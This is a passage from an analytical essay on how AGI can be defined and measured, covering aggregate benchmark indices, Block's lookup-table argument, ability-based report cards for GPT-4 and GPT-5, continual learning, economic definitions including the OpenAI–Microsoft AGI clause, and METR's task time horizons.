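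Riemer and Peter object that such tests measure task performance and not intelligence. A breadth definition equates AGI with performing tasks well, so they are objecting to the definition and not to the exam. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) cautions that a high score would show expert performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest" AGI or the ability to do research independently. This caution is harder to dismiss because the exam covers many subjects but only one kind of task, and especially because Scale AI helped to make the exam.

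Aggregate indices try to get round this by combining many tests. The simplest method is a weighted average, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses. Epoch AI's index relies on a statistical model that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each AI model a single capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

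With a = 1, a model should score 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% if its capability is two units higher, and 98% if it is four units higher. The last two units add only ten percentage points because the benchmark is close to saturation, but a harder benchmark in the collection will still separate a model at two units from one at four. The method can also compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both.

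However, the index describes each AI model by one number. It treats a model that is better on one test as better on all of them, apart from noise, so it can't represent a model that is superb at mathematics and poor at reading diagrams. An average can also hide uneven performance. Suppose 20 tests count equally and the pass mark for each is 60. A model that scores 70 on every test passes all 20. Another model scores 95 on 14 tests and 20 on the other six, so it passes only 14, but its average is higher, at 72.5.

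An index can therefore rise while the breadth that the definition requires stays the same. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes a model with this kind of uneven profile, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At comparable settings, it tied with its main rivals on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. It solves extremely hard problems, but in thezvi's judgement it often can't work out what the user wants.

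### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. But it does no thinking, and all the intelligence in its replies comes from the people who filled in the table.

Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If the judge types just 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, the table needs replies to about 10^1477 possible inputs, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But Block's point was about what behaviour can prove, and Legg and Hutter accept that it applies to their measure as much as to the Turing test. They reply that a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments has the ability that matters to them, even if it works very inefficiently.

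Whether such a machine can learn depends on what its table lists. A table that pairs each question with an answer can't learn anything. Legg and Hutter describe a tiny environment that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, and this table can't follow even that rule because its answers don't depend on its past actions. But a table could instead list the best next action for every possible history. Its hundredth action would then depend on the previous ninety-nine, and from outside it would seem to learn. In Legg and Hutter's framework, every deterministic agent is equivalent to a table like this, so if the machine gets a high score, that is partly because it behaves like a learner.

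Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, does not require an intelligent system to be able to learn. He counts systems that rely on memorised answers as intelligent if the answers are right, and treats the capacity to acquire new abilities as a separate quality. His example is a language model with its parameters frozen and all randomness removed, which he says clearly can't learn. That claim is too strong, because a frozen model can still pick up a rule from examples in its prompt and apply it to the next case, although it can't retain the rule once the prompt is gone.

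Morris and colleagues take the opposite view. The general column of their Levels grid requires "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. A system that performs a broad range of tasks but can't learn new ones therefore doesn't qualify as general. They require only that a system can learn, whereas the ARC tests and the definition based on efficient learning focus on how little experience it needs to do so.

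A crude version of Block's machine is easy to build for any published exam. A file containing the 2,500 correct answers would score 100% on Humanity's Last Exam and be useless for anything else.

### Training for the test

Exam questions can leak into training data, and developers can train models on large numbers of similar questions. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a computer might do well on an IQ test using only special-purpose tricks.

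A benchmark is meant to indicate how well a system does on tasks that are not in it. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from the full range, one can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about 1% of that range, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. This calculation no longer holds if developers trained the system on tasks like those 300 and not on the others. A defender of the breadth definition can say that such training is not cheating, because a model that does accounts well after practising on a million sets of accounts still does accounts well. This is right about the tasks on the test, but it doesn't establish how well the model does the rest.

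The usual remedy is to use questions the developers haven't seen. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety keep some questions for Humanity's Last Exam private to check whether models do suspiciously better on the public ones. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks.

### Choosing the tests

The choice of tests can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Marcus once proposed five tasks for recognising AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that the last task is no longer much of an obstacle. Cooking requires a robot, and Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks from their requirements. A system could therefore fail Marcus's test because it cannot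 cook, which Morris and colleagues would not count against it.

They comment that failing some of Marcus's tasks may show that a system is not AGI, but passing them all might not show that it is. The same applies to any short list of tasks. A longer list helps less if it leaves out the same kinds of task. Questions with one definite answer are easy to grade, so benchmarks contain far more of them than projects that take a week and depend on other people.

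The best reply is that the choice of tests matters less as scores rise across tests that different people designed for different purposes. A model that does well on law exams, programming projects, medical cases and forecasting contests is probably not exploiting a quirk of any one of them. But this argument applies only to the kinds of task that somebody has tested.

### Unreliability

A benchmark usually reports how often a model is right on a single try, but a model that is right 97% of the time may still be hard to rely on. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving 18 models from leading developers 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

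The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

Compounding errors can explain the drop for the top five. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97^4 = 89% of the time, and 50 in a row right 22% of the time. Small error rates therefore matter a great deal in long tasks, unless the model notices and corrects its mistakes.

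People make careless mistakes too, and a definition based on human performance should judge people and models by the same standard. The questions are also not typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues looked for easy ones that leading models get wrong, so the result does not show that models are unreliable on 14% of all easy tasks. But visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests a specific weakness more than carelessness.

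According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release. Google had not yet published any of the questions, so training on published questions can't explain that progress.

### Whether AI is already broad enough

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already broad enough to count as AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages, handle more than text, and learn tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but replied that it needs a standard of performance. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, doesn't meet that standard.

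By February 2026 the models were much better, and Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the case again in a comment in *Nature*. They argue that current systems have general intelligence by reasonable standards, including Turing's. They say general intelligence can't require perfection or expertise in every field, because no person has either. This is a serious problem for the Levels grid, where "Competent AGI" has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks. No person can match the average lawyer, chemist and translator in all three fields.

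In April 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reached the opposite verdict. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the comparison with skilled people on the ground that employers hire specialists, not randomly selected humans. His stronger argument doesn't need that comparison. He lists things at which he thought AI was still worse than almost everyone:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom
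- navigating simple websites, or piloting a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it
- learning from experience over more than about a week
- knowing how confident to be in its own answers

If the list was accurate, the systems of that spring lacked abilities that even an ordinary adult has, so the argument from human specialisation doesn't qualify them as AGI. Todd called them "impressively general, but not yet AGI".

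Some of his assessment soon became outdated. He also rated AI below human experts at original research, and seven months later Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Other parts fit later evidence better. Humanity's First Exam found in November that vision was still the main weakness, and thezvi's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra concerns judgement in everyday work.

Todd also responds to the argument that AI systems already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software around them. He replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that if nobody has built the software yet, nobody has built AGI yet. Morris and colleagues are slightly less strict, because they don't require a system to have been deployed, but they still require a demonstration of what it can do.

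### How far the scaling argument goes

Rising exam scores and aggregate indices strongly support the argument's premise about the trend, at least if scaling means more compute plus better algorithms. They are much weaker evidence that larger pretraining runs are enough. Scale AI noticed in 2025 that models which reason at length before answering tended to do better on Humanity's Last Exam, and that ability comes largely from RL and test-time compute.

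Extrapolation looks fairly safe for closed-ended questions, where the best model scores about 16 points below what experts score in their own fields. It is less safe for vision, where most of the remaining errors are. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning at test time helped far less with vision than with text and symbols. Better training on images might still fix the problem.

Whether the linking premise holds depends on which tasks the definition includes. If AGI means matching the median skilled adult on most tasks with short, checkable answers, compute and algorithms have probably already been enough to reach it, as long as training models to reason counts as ordinary improvement. Even Todd rated AI as expert-level on mathematical and scientific questions with known answers.

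The full Levels definition also covers long projects and skills that a system has to learn after training. Rising exam scores are weak evidence about these abilities, because a model could keep improving on exams without improving at either. To extend the argument to them, researchers would have to show that models also complete more long projects and learn more new skills as scale increases.

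## AGI as matching the full range of human mental abilities

A system can pass most of a long list of tests and still lack an ability that almost every adult has. Such a system is not AGI under definitions that require the full range of human mental abilities.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give the most detailed version. They count a system as AGI if it at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The standard is higher than it sounds, because full marks require mastery of everything tested, which a university degree doesn't guarantee. But it leaves out bodily skills and specialist professional know-how, so a system that meets it may still be unable to do a particular job.

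The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Researchers developed the theory by giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well on history tests too, so both seem to draw on one store of knowledge. Researchers then use a statistical method called factor analysis to find how few underlying abilities could explain all these correlations. The result is a hierarchy with the g factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom.

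### Two report cards from 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10% each. In October 2025 they published scores for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and GPT-5, then two months old:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
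| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, inferring what others believe | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and procedures | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly without making things up | 4% | 4% |
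| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Some of the scores combine very different results. GPT-5's 4% for retrieval consists of 4 out of 6 points for fluency and 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. In reasoning, it got full marks for deduction but none for adaptation, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule from "right" or "wrong" feedback.

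The definition comes with task descriptions and examples but no fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and two graders may disagree. GPT-5's first published total was 58%, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. In August 2026, GPT-5 was still one of only two models listed on the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues, so the scores provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

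### What a zero does to the total

GPT-5's 57% is the arithmetic mean of its ten domain scores, each expressed as a percentage of that domain's maximum, so 7 points out of 10 counts as 70%. Because the scores are averaged, a high score in mathematics can make up for a zero in long-term memory.

The minimum is the lowest of the ten scores, so strengths elsewhere can't make up for the weakest ability. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Under this rule, a strength can partly offset a weakness, but a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero. GPT-5 scores 0 under both rules.

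The rules also disagree about what counts as progress. The second column of figures below supposes that GPT-5's vision became perfect, and the third that its memory storage rose from 0 to 3 out of 10, with everything else unchanged:

| Rule | GPT-5 in 2025 | Perfect vision | Some memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 63 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 30 |

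Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between these rules. All three belong to one family:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s terms are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest domain score as p falls towards minus infinity. No single value of p is obviously right, so Fourati averages M_p over all values from −1 to 1. On this average, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

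Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, but only after replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, since a true zero would make the mean 0. The size of that number matters a lot, because replacing the zero with 1% of full marks would give 39. Fourati also defends the 24% by comparing it to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract puzzles, and arguing that the figures are close. That is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

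The underlying complaint is sound, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded it. They warn that a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and be crippled by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. Fourati's measure would give that system less than 40%.

The choice of rule makes no difference at the official pass mark of 100%, because an average can reach 100% only if every domain does. It does matter for judging how close a system is to passing, and for anyone who would accept a lower pass mark. For example, a system with a total of 95% could have full marks in nine domains and only half marks in the tenth.

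The definition changes which trends are worth watching, whichever rule people prefer. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not raise the score. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the average more than doubled, which looks like rapid progress towards AGI, but the scores for memory storage, retrieval and speed did not change, and the lowest score stayed at zero. The lowest score is more relevant to this definition, and by that measure the trend premise of the scaling argument fails for those two years.

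One can object that a rule based on the weakest ability is too harsh. A blind person would score zero for visual processing, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. The objection is weaker for memory, because a person who lost every new memory overnight would need constant help, however well they could reason.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 paper by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives a different list of faculties. Eight of the ten are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

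Hendrycks and colleagues mostly treat learning as part of memory storage, but Burnell and colleagues make it a separate faculty. They distinguish the two by how they fail. A system that never takes in a correction has failed to learn, while one that takes it in but forgets it a week later has failed to remember. Their learning faculty also includes learning from watching others, from practice and from rewards. A system with a flawless record of its past conversations could therefore do well on storage under the 2025 definition but badly on learning under DeepMind's.

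Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't include it as a domain. Their closest measure is the four points they give for not making things up, since a model that can detect when it is guessing will make up less. But metacognition would also include noticing halfway through a problem that the approach isn't working.

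Hendrycks and colleagues give general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics a domain each, and these three domains supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. Burnell and colleagues spread the same subjects across several faculties. They also measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. GPT-5 might well have looked less advanced on their list, but they have only published hypothetical profiles and have not scored a real system.

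Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and an independent check of the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out, for each faculty, what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

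The human sample is the main improvement on the 2025 scores. "Better than 35% of adults at visual tasks" is much easier to interpret than "4 points out of 10", because the points depend on what level of performance somebody chose to count as full marks.

Matching the median adult in all ten faculties is a demanding standard. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. They are imperfectly correlated, so the true share is larger but still below half. Burnell and colleagues say that a system behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, but by that standard most people can't either. This is a reason to look for serious weaknesses rather than treat every score below the median as disqualifying.

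Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, which are some of the faculties that set this list apart.

### Testing machines with tests made for people

The abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory are patterns in human test scores, which machines need not share. GPT-5 could handle long passages of text in working memory but retained nothing the next day, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult. So inferring a machine's broad ability from a few narrow tests is as risky as inferring it from exam results.

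Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, is a classic test in which a person sees a grid of shapes with one missing and works out which shape completes the pattern. In people it measures reasoning, since almost everyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. They beat most people with text but did worse than most with pictures, so the picture version was measuring the models' visual perception as much as their reasoning.

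Poor vision also lowers a model's scores in several domains. GPT-5 lost six points for visual processing, three for visual working memory and two for finding rules, a task that Khoja and Hiscott think it failed mainly because of perception. Poor vision could therefore account for up to 11 of its 43 missing points. The ten domains are less separate than the report card suggests, and one improvement in vision could raise several scores together.

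Tools cause a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues point out that a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They still prefer to test the whole system, built-in tools included, because developers increasingly sell models and tools as one product. To address the problem, they suggest giving the human sample the same tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, argue that ordinary benchmarks are misleading because a machine's strength in one ability can mask the lack of another. They call this a "capability contortion". For example, a model with no long-term memory can reread a very long transcript before each reply, and a model that remembers facts unreliably can look them up. Tests of single abilities are meant to expose such workarounds.

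This is a good argument for testing abilities one at a time, but it doesn't show that a test made for people isolates the same ability in a machine. And if a system rereads a transcript as a workaround, but recalls everything a person would for as long as a person would, it is hard to see why the rereading should disqualify it. Hendrycks and colleagues' best answer is that rereading takes too much computation and becomes too unreliable when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. That is a claim about performance, and a test that lasted several weeks could check it.

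### Which gaps ordinary engineering can close

Khoja, who wrote the definition with 32 others, and Hiscott examine the domains in which GPT-5 lost points. They sort the advances that might be needed into three sizes: business-as-usual engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift as large as the pretrained transformer. They conclude that business-as-usual engineering is enough to close every gap but one.

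Khoja and Hiscott's evidence is mostly recent progress. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. A straight line through the two model scores reaches the human average in mid-2026. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a factual quiz, but Anthropic's models gave far fewer, so developers evidently had some way to reduce the problem. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the shortfall in hearing is just due to neglect, since a start-up called Sesame had built better voice models than the largest companies.

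Models have kept improving since then, but vision was still the main weakness that Kelly and colleagues found in November 2026.

The exception is long-term memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott think needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model with a total score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When he reposted *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 80% chance that a system would score at least 8 out of 10 for memory storage by the end of 2028.

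*Continual Learning*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, argues instead that AGI's arrival is impossible to predict because models still lack continual learning, meaning learning that goes on after a model's release. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists this ability among six problems that need basic research. Neither side expects bigger models alone to supply it, but they disagree about how hard the research is.

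Each side has a precedent. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning. Two years later, after one breakthrough in training, GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. But researchers have known for more than 35 years why neural networks struggle to keep learning, and they still haven't solved the problem.

### Three ways to fill the memory gap

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters. Training it on something new changes those parameters and can erase what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately, while the neocortex changes slowly. AI companies avoid the problem by freezing a model's parameters before release.

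A frozen model can't adjust when people adapt to it. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which reached the top league and then stopped climbing. Some leading players suspect that it had so few opponents at that level that they played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. The essay's claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field has aged badly, since Claude's proof came a year later, but its point about frozen skills doesn't depend on that claim.

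One possible remedy is a longer context window, the amount of material a model can consider at once. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the optimists' reasoning that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, developers could perhaps fit those six months into the window. Models do learn well within a session. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once leading models work out how one of the benchmark's unfamiliar games functions, they generally play it about as efficiently as people. But six months of work includes meetings, screens and diagrams as well as text, and video fills a context window far faster than text.

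A second remedy is to store information outside the model and fetch it when needed. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe similar memory features as already widely used. A system that saves a summary of every conversation could answer several of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions for memory storage, such as recalling yesterday's shopping list. It would have more trouble with skills that are hard to write down. Ren and Khoja require a system to learn from its mistakes over several weeks and generally stop repeating them. A saved note helps with that only if the system retrieves it at the right moment and can apply it.

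How much credit such a system deserves depends on the definition. Burnell and colleagues care only whether a memory works, not how, so good notes would count in full. Hendrycks and colleagues think retrieving documents can't replace an integrated memory. They would prefer a component that keeps updating the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

The third remedy is to change the parameters after release, which Pacchiardi and colleagues say is still being researched. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* explains the main approaches: replaying old data alongside the new, protecting the parameters that matter most for earlier skills, and adding capacity for each new skill. Google's Nested Learning instead updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Its prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer and found details buried in long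 documents better than several rivals. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says these results don't solve the problem of forgetting. He also sees a commercial obstacle, because a model that keeps changing may behave differently for each user, and companies trust a model partly because it behaves consistently over time.

Experts disagree about how hard continual learning is. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that it is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is a major bottleneck. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though he has a stake in the answer because he co-founded a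 lab to build agents that learn continually.

Whether scaling is enough for this kind of AGI depends largely on which remedy works. If long context windows are sufficient, much of the missing ability could come from using more compute on each task, and the all-compute claim could still be true. If saved notes are sufficient, the missing part is software around the model. But if a model has to change its own parameters, larger versions of the frozen models of 2025 would never qualify, because nothing they learned would outlast the session. The compute-plus-algorithms claim would then depend on whether a method for continual learning counts as an ordinary improvement. Khoja and Hiscott expect such a method to be about as big a step as the first reasoning models, so anyone who considers those models an ordinary improvement has a reason to consider continual learning one too.

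## AGI as doing most economically valuable work

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do, regardless of the mental abilities behind it. Similarly, an employer who pays for a finished set of accounts doesn't care whether the bookkeeper remembers last month's figures or looks them up.

The best-known definition of this kind comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), uses a looser definition, which covers systems that can do most such work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. A system that only matched humans would meet RAND's definition but not OpenAI's. RAND's definition also doesn't mention autonomy.

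### What the charter's wording leaves open

"Most" work could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages. Take an imaginary economy of 100 workers:

| Kind of work | Workers | Wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, cleaning and building | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million |
| Office work | 30 | $70,000 | $2.1 million |
| Specialist desk work | 10 | $200,000 | $2.0 million |

A system that can do all desk work but nothing physical covers 40% of jobs and 69% of wages, so it counts as AGI if we measure work by wages but not if we measure it by jobs. Another system might do 80% of the tasks in every occupation but no whole job, so it would count as AGI only if we measure work by tasks.

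Wages also change. Once software translates documents for pennies, translation is no longer worth much, so the system's success can reduce its share of valuable work. The charter could solve this by fixing the mix of work at a stated year, say 2018, but it doesn't. It also leaves open whether unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, has economic value.

The charter doesn't exclude physical labour, so on a plain reading plumbing and nursing count. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their levels, and many people who use the charter's wording seem to do the same without saying so. The choice matters for the scaling argument because anyone who includes physical work needs evidence about robots, which exam scores and coding tests don't provide.

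Cost also matters. A system that writes better contracts than a lawyer but costs ten times as much outperforms the lawyer in one sense, but no firm would use it. The evaluation group METR has proposed a measure for this called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on people buy the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). The AI is the better deal up to that budget, after which people are.

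METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 a run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Further gains were also hard to find, because volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

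"Highly autonomous" rules out systems that only make people faster. If one accountant with an AI assistant does the work of two accountants, the assistant still hasn't outperformed an accountant on its own.

### Neighbouring thresholds

People often treat three other milestones as equivalent to the charter's AGI, and they can come apart from it.

A replaceable remote worker is a system that an employer could use in place of someone who works entirely through a computer. This definition excludes physical labour but requires the system to do whole jobs, including attending meetings, interpreting vague instructions and dealing with colleagues who don't answer email.

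Automating AI research is a much narrower threshold than doing most economically valuable work, because a system that could do everything an AI researcher does might still be useless at most other occupations. This threshold gets so much attention because reaching it could speed up progress towards all the others.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One way to measure such a transition is by the growth rate of world output, which has lately been about 3% a year. Output doubles in 23 years at that rate, but would double in under three at 30% a year. A system able to do most paid work would not be transformative if governments banned it or if nobody could afford to run many copies.

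Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and societal transformation for this reason. The charter's definition falls under capability, and transformative AI falls under societal transformation.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI agreed in 2019 to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

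The charter's wording is too loose for a contract like that. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had added a financial test. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, to count as AGI, OpenAI's systems would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate the maximum returns owed to its early investors, about $100 billion.

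Profit is easier to audit, but it is a poor measure of ability. A company can make large profits without AGI, as Alphabet did in 2024 when it earned about $100 billion, mostly from advertising. Conversely, if several companies built systems that could do most paid work, competition could push prices so low that none of them made much money.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, instead of leaving the judgment to OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The panel would still have needed to decide what "most" means. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI came earlier.

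On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would become non-exclusive and run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause had been dropped. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) confirms that the companies scrapped it and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position who was glad to be rid of "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". Under the amended contract, neither the licence nor the payments depend on whether anyone has built AGI.

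### Measuring work in hours

Under an economic definition, the relevant evidence is whether systems can complete work that somebody would pay for. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the most widely cited measure, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, not the time the model takes, which is usually much shorter.

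METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where good timings are missing.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run programs and see the results. METR checks the runs for cheating.
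3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t)))

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 73% of two-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about an hour and a half.

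Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the horizons of some leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months is about seven and a half doublings. That fits METR's (2026) estimate of a 131-day doubling time for models released since 2023.

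The individual time horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those timings, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour estimate could become 5 or 28 hours.

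Forecasters have tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, she already thought that was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities have also become harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

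### Measuring finished work

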